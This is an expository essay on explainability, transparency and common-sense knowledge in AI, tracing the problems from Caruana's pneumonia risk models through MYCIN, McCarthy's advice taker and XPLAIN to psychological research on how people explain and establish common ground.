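# Transparency, explainability and common-sense world knowledge as open problems in machine learning research

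## What do transparency, explainability, common sense and equal dialogue mean?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. This often produces accurate systems whose workings people cannot follow. Researchers in transparency and explainability try to make those workings understandable. Others try to give machines common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts that people never bother to state, or to develop dialogue in which people and machines can question and correct each other. These problems are older than today's systems, and a case from hospital medicine shows why it is hard to solve one of them alone.

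### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared several learning methods for estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, and according to one strange rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than those without. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this case and applies a newer kind of model to the data.

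The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana later told Communications of the ACM, more briefly, that asthma patients get care faster. Either way, a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

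The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have fixed that, for instance by retraining without asthmatics. But they worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could find by inspecting them. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the networks might recommend sending them home as well. So the team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stored it as a single weight that a person could set to zero or flip from negative to positive.

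For the 2015 paper Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Each record had 46 features, such as age, heart rate, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. Their model was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

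Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature into a risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability. For example, a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, and one point raises a 10% risk to about 23%. The model is accurate because the curves can take any shape, and a doctor can still view each one as a graph. The pneumonia model had 56 of them, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs.

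It scored 0.857, slightly ahead of random forests, a popular but unreadable method, at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, the new model matched the best of the old neural networks on this data. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this problem, but the data consisted of 46 well-chosen medical measurements, and it would be rash to extend the finding to photographs or text.

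The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the mistake was visible on the second graph. Caruana and colleagues say it can be repaired by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing a graph does not shift the predictions as a whole, because the training procedure centres every graph on an average score of zero. The researchers also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had missed, and they suspected the same cause. They do not report that any hospital used an edited model, so the case shows that the repair is possible but not how many patients it would help.

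A readable graph was not enough to find the fault. None of the 46 features recorded what treatment the patient went on to receive, so the data could not show that the asthma score really reflected good care. People had to supply that explanation from medical knowledge (asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous) and common sense (people who look as if they are in danger get looked after first). Test scores would not have helped either, because the test patients came from the same hospitals, with the same habits of care, so the asthma term probably improved the test scores. In a slide deck, Caruana (2017) imagines a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, and says it is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

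The last requirement was a way to act on what the expert knew. Caruana told Communications of the ACM that leaving asthma out of the data is a poor way to do this, because other variables correlate with asthma and the model can learn the same misleading pattern from them. He prefers to leave such variables in, see how the model uses them, and remove them afterwards if necessary.

An expert could correct the model by changing its graph, but the model could not request a reason for the change or flag a curve that the expert had redrawn wrongly. It also could not help with the open question about chest pain. The case is a good argument for editable models, but it only shows what is missing for two-way conversation.

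### Why a neural network's numbers do not explain themselves

A neural network consists of many small calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes its output to units in the next layer. The first layer receives the input (pixels, words, blood values) and the last produces the answer. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights. They start at random values, and over very many examples training adjusts each one in the direction that slightly reduces the network's error. The numbers the units compute for a particular input are called the network's activations.

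Anyone who has a network's file can print every weight, but the weights don't correspond to anything a reader would recognise. The additive model has one graph for asthma, whereas a typical network feeds the asthma input to every unit in the first layer, which mixes it with age, temperature and the other inputs, and the next layer mixes the results again. No single weight holds the asthma rule, so there is no single weight to correct. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a network spreads its knowledge over a vast number of connected units, which makes it hard to extract symbols that a person could read.

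Neural networks also represent words as lists of numbers. The Computing Research Association's *A Research Roadmap for Self-Aware Learning* gives the example of "duck", which a network might store as 300 numbers. Similar words get similar lists, which is very useful for translation. But the individual numbers need not match anything in how people think about ducks, such as that a duck is a kind of waterfowl and a waterfowl is a kind of bird. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, learn to continue text and have the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

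### The vocabulary

*Transparency* is the degree to which a person can inspect how a system works, whether or not anyone explains it. *Explainability* is the degree to which someone can account for the system's outputs in terms a given person understands. People often confuse the two words. Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, complained in Communications of the ACM that the field had no clear picture of transparency, and asked "transparent to whom, and in what fashion?" Her question is about explainability, which always depends on the audience, since an explanation that satisfies a medical system's programmer may be useless to a patient.

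A transparent model can still need a separate explanation. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Every term could be inspected, but no doctor is going to study 4,000 graphs. The researchers instead showed, for each of three patients, the six terms that raised the risk most. These were good explanations of the predictions, but necessarily partial ones, because they left out the other terms.

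In the additive model, those scores are part of the calculation. A neural network has no such scores, so researchers usually use a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterward without changing the model. The most common type is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. For language models, another candidate explanation is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

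Any of these explanations can be wrong. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding right. Suppose a tool attributes an asthmatic patient's low risk score to her age and normal temperature, when the score was low mainly because of the model's asthma term. A doctor would find the explanation sensible, but would not learn that the model had treated asthma as lowering the risk, which is what the doctor needed to know.

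*Common-sense knowledge* means everyday facts and expectations about objects, people and causes that speakers assume others share. That assumption makes the knowledge hard to collect. A panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence observes that text contains explicit information about the world but leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers take for granted (AAAI, 2025). A *world model* is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, which a system can use to predict. The pneumonia model has very little of a world model. Caruana and colleagues stress that it records correlations, not causes. It can therefore estimate the risk of a patient who got the usual care, but not what would happen if the hospital withheld that care, which was the question that mattered for admissions.

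*Equal dialogue* is an exchange in which either party can ask, answer, challenge and correct, and a correction changes what the other does. "Equal" means that both parties can do these things. It doesn't concern machines' moral standing or require both parties to know the same amount; a patient can correct a doctor about where it hurts. AAAI calls part of this *directability*, meaning that users can control and modify a system's behaviour. Directability covers only the human half of the exchange, so the expert who redrew the asthma graph would have directability but not dialogue.

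### Two kinds of grounding

"Grounding" causes more confusion than any other word in this area, because researchers use it for two unrelated-looking problems.

*Symbol grounding* is the connection between a system's words or symbols and the things they refer to. In the pneumonia data, asthma was a column of ones and zeros. The doctors connected that column with inflamed airways and people fighting for breath, while the model used only its correlation with survival. *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction* (2025) calls for "contextual grounding", meaning that systems should combine text, images and sensor readings into one coherent model of a situation. Its programme would mostly supply symbol grounding.

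*Common ground* is the knowledge that both parties to a conversation know they share. They build it up and repair it as they talk. If a nurse tells a colleague "she's worse than this morning", the colleague understands only because both of them know which patient "she" refers to, and each knows that the other knows. When that shared knowledge is missing, the colleague asks "who?" and the nurse names the patient.

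Connecting words to the world and establishing common ground with another person are different abilities, and a system can have one without the other. A thermostat's reading is tied to the temperature of the room, but a thermostat can't work through a misunderstanding with its user. Two readers arguing about Sherlock Holmes share common ground even though the name refers to no real person. The two abilities also call for different remedies when they are missing. Cameras and robot bodies might help a machine connect "asthma" with wheezing, but they would not teach it to notice that a doctor has misunderstood its answer.

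### The same problems on the research agendas

Research planners have grouped these problems together for years. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), in its May 2019 draft, presents the results of three workshops under the headings of integrated intelligence, meaningful interaction and self-aware learning. The first includes a call for open, shared repositories of world knowledge that machines can use. The second covers collaboration between people and AI systems, and trustworthy behaviour. In the chapter on self-aware learning, the Computing Research Association asks that AI systems be able to explain their reasoning and communicate their limits. Its reason is that people affected by AI systems' conclusions in criminal justice and lending have a right to contest them.

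DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was by then addressing similar problems in separate programmes. Communicating with Computers aimed for two-way communication, so that machines could collaborate with people through language, gesture and other natural means rather than only take orders. Explainable AI sought learning methods that stay accurate while producing systems that users can understand, trust to the right degree and manage. Machine Common Sense was meant to give machines the basic understanding of objects, people and places that small children have, and to develop systems that learn from the web to answer everyday common-sense questions.

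Six years after the roadmap, these problems remained open. In a July 2025 paper for the Computing Community Consortium, which had also co-organised the roadmap, Jensen and colleagues acknowledged the impressive abilities of current neural networks but said the networks still fall short on interpretability. They look to embodied AI, systems that learn by acting in a physical or simulated world, for more robust common sense. For interaction, they propose "human-centered AI", which would build social understanding into a system from the start instead of adding it later through an interface, as is current practice.

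An agenda shows only that researchers consider a problem unsolved. Listing three problems together does not show that they depend on each other, and the asthma graph is better evidence of that dependence. Still, researchers hold fairly strong opinions about the listed problems. AAAI surveyed 475 people in the field, and 71.7% of those who answered its questions on reasoning rated explainability and verifiability as very important. Around 60% of those who answered on trustworthiness, which the panel defines to include whether people can understand a system, did not expect a solution soon.

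## Why did the first programs that explained themselves lack the knowledge to do it well?

Expert systems, the best-known AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, stored their knowledge in a form that people could read, unlike the weights of a neural network. Their builders wrote down a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, which a program applied to new cases. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood, and it could explain itself on request. Its explanations still disappointed people, mostly because the rules left out knowledge that a good explanation needed.

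### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that draw conclusions about identity. If a rule had a condition MYCIN could not yet check, checking that condition became a new goal, which it pursued by trying more rules or asking the doctor. A typical rule is that if the organism's gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test) is negative and its shape is a coccus (a sphere), there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

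*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the design that let MYCIN explain its reasoning. The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into English without a prewritten text for it. During a consultation, the program also kept a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and why any of those rules had failed.

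In the printed exchange, MYCIN's 15th question is whether the patient's infection is hospital-acquired. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN first displays its interpretation of the word (why is it important to know whether the patient caught the infection in hospital?) and then displays Rule 37. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch it in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

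The doctor types WHY again, and the display moves up a level to show that MYCIN is using Rule 3 to find the organism's identity, which requires its category. To move down instead, the doctor types HOW 1.3, which asks how MYCIN established the third condition on the list. It had used Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. Typing HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, returns "You said so" and a reference to question 11.

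WHY moves up the tree of goals, and HOW moves down it until the doctor reaches something he or she typed in. A second component accepted questions in simple English during or after the consultation. It could describe how MYCIN decides that an organism might be streptococcus, or explain why MYCIN had not reached some conclusion by showing what had blocked the relevant rules. But it could not answer whether two organisms had the same identity, so the doctor had to ask about each and compare the answers.

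These explanations were faithful, which is rare today, because the rule on the screen was the rule the program was about to use. But Preece (2018), in *Asking 'Why' in AI*, points out that WHY and HOW explained only the rules, and that other parts of MYCIN, such as the code that listed recommended drugs, stayed opaque to the user.

The bigger limitation was that MYCIN could interpret WHY in only one way. William Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", that MYCIN translated the word into a question about which of its rules contained the current goal and what that rule concluded.

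In his example, MYCIN asks whether J. Smith, a patient with meningitis, is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Asking WHY three times in a row brings up three rules. If Smith is not a compromised host, he is definitely not immunosuppressed. If he is not immunosuppressed, he has definitely not received corticosteroids. If he is receiving corticosteroids, that is evidence for *E. coli* and a few other bacteria. The doctor answers no, and MYCIN records as certain that Smith has had no steroids. A doctor who forgot about Smith's steroids while answering the general question about his defences would have ruled them out without noticing. The display shows each step but never states that steroids impair the immune response, which is the medical fact that explains the steps.

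### The rules left out their reasons

Clancey discovered how much knowledge MYCIN lacked when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had reasonably assumed that rules taken from experts would make good lessons, and he was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanation facility could do for a student.

Clancey's main example is a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. MYCIN could print this rule but could not explain to a student why it was right, because the rule depends on a chain of facts that nobody had entered. Tetracycline binds into growing bone, a process called chelation, and this permanently discolours the teeth. Discolouration is an undesirable change to the body, so doctors should avoid the drug. The rule had bothered Clancey for years. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of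 a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls joining the project in January 1975 and writing an essay that April called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?"

The experts could reasonably leave out the steps between a child's age and the decision, because those steps are the same for every patient and a rule that skips them gives the same advice as one that includes them. Clancey also found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or took so long to produce a reason that they clearly had not been using it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to get explanations by copying down what experts do, because both the experts and the program perform well without the reasons.

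Some rules can be explained without a causal story, by citing a definition or the properties that identify a class of bacteria. Others rest on common sense, which Clancey calls world facts. For example, a male patient is not pregnant, and a young man might be a military recruit and therefore live in crowded quarters where disease spreads. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism, because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN stored all of these in the same format, without labels to distinguish biological laws from assumptions about patients. Its knowledge base also never explicitly stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

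MYCIN also couldn't explain the order of its questions, and often it had no medical reason for that order, even where a doctor might have had one. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If a student wanted to know why it considered alcoholism before steroids, the faithful answer could be that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

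Clancey objects to simply adding the missing steps because there is no natural place to stop. A full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Somebody has to choose which steps to give, and the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the listener already knows. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug can blacken teeth, and don't ask why that would be bad.

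He wrote a small program to test a way of choosing. Bacterial infections tend to follow the same script. An organism enters the body, travels to some site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. The program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in this script. For a rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus* meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that it makes the patient a compromised host. This is better than printing the rule, but the reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels through the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

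A satisfying reason can also be false. Teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" so that they would remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but it remains a good way to remember the rule. Clancey had once thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he described them as rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret a rule and improve it later but do not prove it right.

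### What MYCIN could not have mentioned

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, saw a wider gap in the same program. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) grants that MYCIN, used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. But he complains that expert systems are brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually do not recognise when they have left it.

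He began with the things MYCIN could have information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. The list did not include doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It barely included patients, since MYCIN never compared one patient's infection with another's.

If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it will recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over, because cholera drains the body of fluid. McCarthy uses this case in the section of the lecture called *Common Sense Knowledge* to illustrate an unsolved problem. The antibiotic and the fluid loss act at the same time, and the existing ways of representing events could not conveniently express this. MYCIN did not predict the effects of treatment,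 so a doctor could not ask it what would happen if the patient took penicillin.

WHY and HOW would not have exposed this mistake. Tetracycline does kill the bacteria, so a doctor could have inspected every rule behind the recommendation and found each one sound. The mistake arose because no rule contained the relevant facts.

A fair objection is that MYCIN was built for blood infections and meningitis, and that any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea. McCarthy makes a similar point in the discussion printed under *Common Sense Reasoning*, where he says that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense and that it is "not clear" whether MYCIN needs any of its own. This works as long as the doctor knows which parts of medicine the program leaves out, but MYCIN could not provide that information.

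McCarthy had been making the general case for 25 years. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve by telling it things. They would need to know no more about its inner workings than they would about those of a person they were instructing. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. He also argued that a program can learn only what someone could have told it.

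His worked example is a trip to the airport. The program receives facts such as these:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)

The program also has rules: *at* is transitive, so whatever is at the desk is at home too; a person can walk between places at home; someone who is at the car can drive between places in the county. Given the goal want(at(I, airport)), the program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving to the airport will achieve it, and start with the walk. The deduction took 17 premises, and McCarthy had no complete answer to how a program would pick those 17 out of everything it had stored.

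The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". One of his objections was to the word *at*. If it means something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of", it can't be transitive, or everything would be in the immediate neighbourhood of everything else. This objection anticipated much of the later trouble. People use "at" without defining it and adjust its meaning to the situation, but McCarthy had to write down a single meaning, and Bar-Hillel found a flaw in it. The later Cyc project faced the same problem with hand-written facts on a far larger scale.

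By 1984 McCarthy had a clearer idea of why if-then rules were the wrong way to store common-sense knowledge. Colliding objects often make a noise, and people can use this fact to make a noise or avoid making one, to explain a noise or a silence, or to work out that the dog will bark if a burglar steps on the gravel. A rule of MYCIN's kind ties the fact to just one of these uses. McCarthy also wanted programs to reason by defaults, such as assuming that a bird can fly unless there is some reason to think it can't. The technique he proposed, called circumscription, assumes that exceptions are as few as the known facts allow. He thought conversation relied on defaults too. If a customer orders a birdcage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though he never mentioned that birds fly. But a customer whose bird is a penguin should say so, because the builder will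 otherwise assume it can fly.

The advice taker would have let users change what it did by making a plain statement, which is half of an equal dialogue. McCarthy called the existing ways of changing programs "education by brain surgery". Expert systems did not let users change them with a plain statement. MYCIN replied "unrecognized response" when a doctor entered a bacterium that was not on its list, and only its programmers could add Legionnaires' disease, which doctors did not understand until after MYCIN was finished.

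### Keeping the reasons

To fix this, Clancey built a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the diagnostic strategy and the classification of diseases explicitly so that explanations could refer to them. William Swartout (1983) went further in *XPLAIN* and tried to record the reasons behind a program as it was being written.

His test case was an older program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered in its place. Some asked how it calculated a number. Others asked for a justification, such as why the dose should be temporarily reduced. He explained that the patient had surgery coming up, which can make patients more sensitive to digitalis. There were also questions about what the program's terms meant. One user, asked by the program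 whether kidney function was stable, did not know what to answer for a patient whose kidneys were working badly but no worse than before.

The old program could handle only the first kind. It translated its own code into English, including the bookkeeping. To explain how it had dealt with one condition, it reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. It never said plainly that it was going to lower the dose, or explained why.

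XPLAIN solved this by writing the advisory program itself. Swartout gave it a domain model, which contained causal facts, and domain principles, which contained methods. Low potassium in the blood, high calcium and digitalis, for example, all increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. One domain principle was to look for any finding that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, and to reduce the dose if the patient has it. XPLAIN matched this principle against the causal facts, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a dose check for each. It recorded these steps as a tree that ran from "administer digitalis" at the top down to simple arithmetic.

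The explanations came from that record. When the new program requests the potassium level and the user types "why?", it prints that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium increases automaticity and may lead to fibrillation, and that digitalis also increases automaticity, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks the same about calcium, the answer is shorter and mentions the parallel with potassium. Swartout invites readers to compare the old and new printouts. The new ones are plainly better, although this comparison is weaker evidence than a trial with doctors.

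Writing the reasons down also exposed an error in the old program, which treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as something that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the new principle because its effect did not add to the others in the required way. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema instead slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body. As with the asthma graph, the error became visible when somebody had to reconcile a working model with medical knowledge.

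XPLAIN could justify a step only as far as its causal facts went, and a person had to supply those facts. Swartout describes the principle of giving less of a dangerous drug as a common-sense notion, and the program had it because he typed it in. XPLAIN did not address the third kind of question, where the user's understanding of a word differs from the program's definition. It also could not convey how much its advice mattered. For example, it might recommend at 11 p.m. that the doctor wait three hours before the next dose. A few hours make little difference with digitalis, so a sensible doctor would not wake the patient at 2 a.m., but the program could not indicate that the timing was flexible.

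MYCIN also handled follow-up questions poorly. A doctor who did not understand one of its answers could type WHY again, but MYCIN would then show the next rule up and never try again to explain the same point. In the late 1980s Johanna Moore and Swartout developed what they called a reactive approach to explanation. Their system planned each answer based on what the answer was supposed to achieve, and saved the plan. It could then use the plan to work out what a follow-up "why?" referred to, or to explain the point another way if the first explanation had failed.

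This work belonged to the Explainable Expert Systems project, which continued XPLAIN's idea of generating a program and recording the reasons for its design. Preece describes its dialogue component as going far beyond MYCIN's WHY and HOW, because it interpreted questions in context and drew its answers from the design record. He notes as a weakness that some of the record, such as choices that make a system easier to maintain, matters more to developers than to users. The component could also only explain, justify and paraphrase. If a doctor thought the advice was wrong, the conversation might produce a better explanation, but changing the advice meant changing the knowledge base and generating the program again.

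### Did anyone want the explanations?

Doctors said it was more important for a program to explain its decisions than to never make a mistake. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey by Teach and Shortliffe first published in 1981, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Common sense came sixth, at 0.75, and opinions on it varied more. The demand that a system never make an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45.

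The 146 doctors surveyed were not representative of the profession. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians who answered a mailed survey that only 41% of recipients returned. This may matter less than it seems, since the subgroups that differed in their expectations of computers did not differ in their demands. A more serious problem is that the survey asked doctors what they would want from a hypothetical machine. Nearly half of them had never used a computer, and they could agree that a machine should explain itself without having to give up anything in return.

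The machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich says in his talk slides *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (2016) that companies selling expert systems in the 1980s found that buyers insisted on an "Explanation Facility", but that "no one ever used these in practice". He calls this the explanation paradox.

The slide gives no data, and "no one ever" is surely an exaggeration. If it is roughly right, users may have stopped asking for explanations because the answers were bad. The facilities of the period mostly printed rules, and people who tried to use the printouts often found them unhelpful, as Clancey did when he tried to teach with them. Preece reports that HOW was of little use to MYCIN's developers because the difficult bugs came from unexpected interactions between many rules. It is also possible that the people who demanded the feature were not the people who used the programs, or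 that most programs need to offer explanations even though hardly anyone uses them.

Dietterich suggests instead that people are surprisingly willing to trust a system after a little experience with it. If he is right, users would not have read better explanations either. Comparing how often people asked for explanations in systems that gave real justifications and in systems that printed rules would help to decide between these accounts, but the slide doesn't include such records. I would not read it as evidence that users didn't need explanations, since people who trust a system too much need them most.

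He adds two guesses, both posed as questions, about where the trust comes from. Users may overestimate how general the system's knowledge is, or they may assume that it works from broad principles when it relies on thousands of memorised cases. MYCIN used rules rather than memorised cases, but the same assumption would have been dangerous there too. A doctor who believed that MYCIN understood infectious disease in general would expect it to mention fluids for a cholera patient, and would see no reason to type WHY when it didn't.

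## Why does an explanation depend on shared knowledge and on conversation?

The builders of expert systems worked before most of the psychological research on explanation existed, so they largely had to guess what a good explanation was. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI researchers were still guessing decades later. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. His earlier, small study had found that papers on explainable AI rarely cited such research. He thinks the experts who build a decision-making program are badly placed to judge whether its explanations help other people.

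### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller draws four findings from this research. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two of the many causes. They want causes more than probabilities. They treat an explanation as part of a social exchange, in which the explainer considers what the listener believes.

The facts relevant to a why-question depend on the alternative the asker has in mind, which Miller calls the foil. He imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a fly and not a beetle, "it has six legs" is true but useless, because beetles have six legs too. The program should mention the eyes, since in Miller's simplified table flies have five and beetles have two.

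People often ask why something happened without saying what they are comparing it with. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) gives the example of asking why the US dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the questioner means "rather than winning by conventional means", the usual answer is that an invasion would have killed many people. If they mean "on Japan in 1945 but not on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that the US had no nuclear retaliation to fear in 1945.

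Even a simple event has far more causes than anyone wants to hear. Miller describes a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, which Hilton diagrammed with over 20 events and 30 causes. Kahneman and Tversky had given participants two versions of this story. Mr. Jones took an unusual route home to enjoy the view in one version, and took his normal route but left early in the other. In both, a truck driven by a drugged teenager hit his car. Participants imagined they were Mr. Jones's relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change whichever part of his journey was unusual. When they imagined being the teenager's relatives, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

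People do use probabilities in judging explanations, but not very well, so Miller's claim about probabilities needs some care. He is surely right that a student who scored 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students scored around 50%. But he also describes experiments by Lombrozo in which participants chose between one disease that explained all of a patient's symptoms and a combination of diseases. They preferred the single disease even when they had figures that made the combination more likely, though the figures weakened this preference. It weakened again when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the combination directly.

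### How people pick out a cause

Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people select a cause by comparing what happened with how things normally go. Conditions present in both cases become background, and people call a necessary condition "the cause" if it is missing from the normal case.

The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both a faulty seal and oxygen in the atmosphere. People cite the seal as the explanation because oxygen is present at every shuttle launch, while most shuttles have sound seals. They do so even though, in Miller's account, the oxygen is a known cause and the seal only a likely one.

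The mechanism requires the explainer to know what is normal, and data on how often things happen would supply only part of that knowledge. Miller reports that Kahneman and Tversky's participants did not simply mentally undo the least probable event. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne, a man in a story visits his parents, buys a newspaper and stops for a burger, and participants were more likely to blame the stops they thought inappropriate, such as the burger. "Normal" evidently covers what people ought to do as well as what they usually do, and an explainer needs common-sense knowledge to judge either.

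Not all psychologists accept this account. The older view is that people find causes through covariation, by noticing what is present when an effect occurs and absent when it doesn't. Hilton and Slugoski argued that people's judgements differ systematically from what such models predict. Cheng and Novick (1991) defend a version of the covariation view in which people look only at a "focal set", the events that the context of the question brings to mind. If the focal set is shuttle launches, people don't treat oxygen as a cause because it never varies.

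For someone building an explainer, the dispute matters less than it seems. A program that follows Cheng and Novick still has to work out which events the questioner has in mind, because people rarely state them when they ask.

### What the listener already knows

The philosopher Paul Grice described four rules, or maxims, that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear, brief and orderly. Hilton applied these rules to explanations. They help explain why Clancey's tetracycline explanation could stop at blackened teeth.

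*Attribution in Conversational Context* tested whether people adjust explanations to the listener. As Miller describes the study, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. They then explained the assault to one of the researchers, who supposedly knew about George's character, or about the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants picked unusual facts that they thought the listener did not have. The result held in a second experiment, where people who closely monitor the impression they make were no better at adjusting their explanations than others, and if anything worse.

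Irrelevant details in an explanation can mislead people. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. In a later study, the effect disappeared when researchers told participants that the facts were chosen at random from David's history. People seem to assume that the facts they are told are relevant, so a program that lists every factor in a decision may lead its users to take trivial ones seriously.

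The researchers told George's explainers what the listener knew, an advantage that real explainers often lack. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people find this out for themselves, a way of building common ground that they call "grounding".

Clark and Brennan discuss a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Alan *presents* the question by uttering it, but he has not successfully asked it until Barbara *accepts* it by giving evidence that she understands, which she does by starting to answer. Her understanding need not be perfect. They only have to mutually believe that she has understood well enough for their present purpose. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion.

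Silence is weak evidence that a listener has understood, so people look for clearer signs. A listener can say "uh huh", keep paying attention or, usually better, give a reply that fits what was said. A reply that doesn't fit exposes a misunderstanding that neither person would otherwise have noticed.

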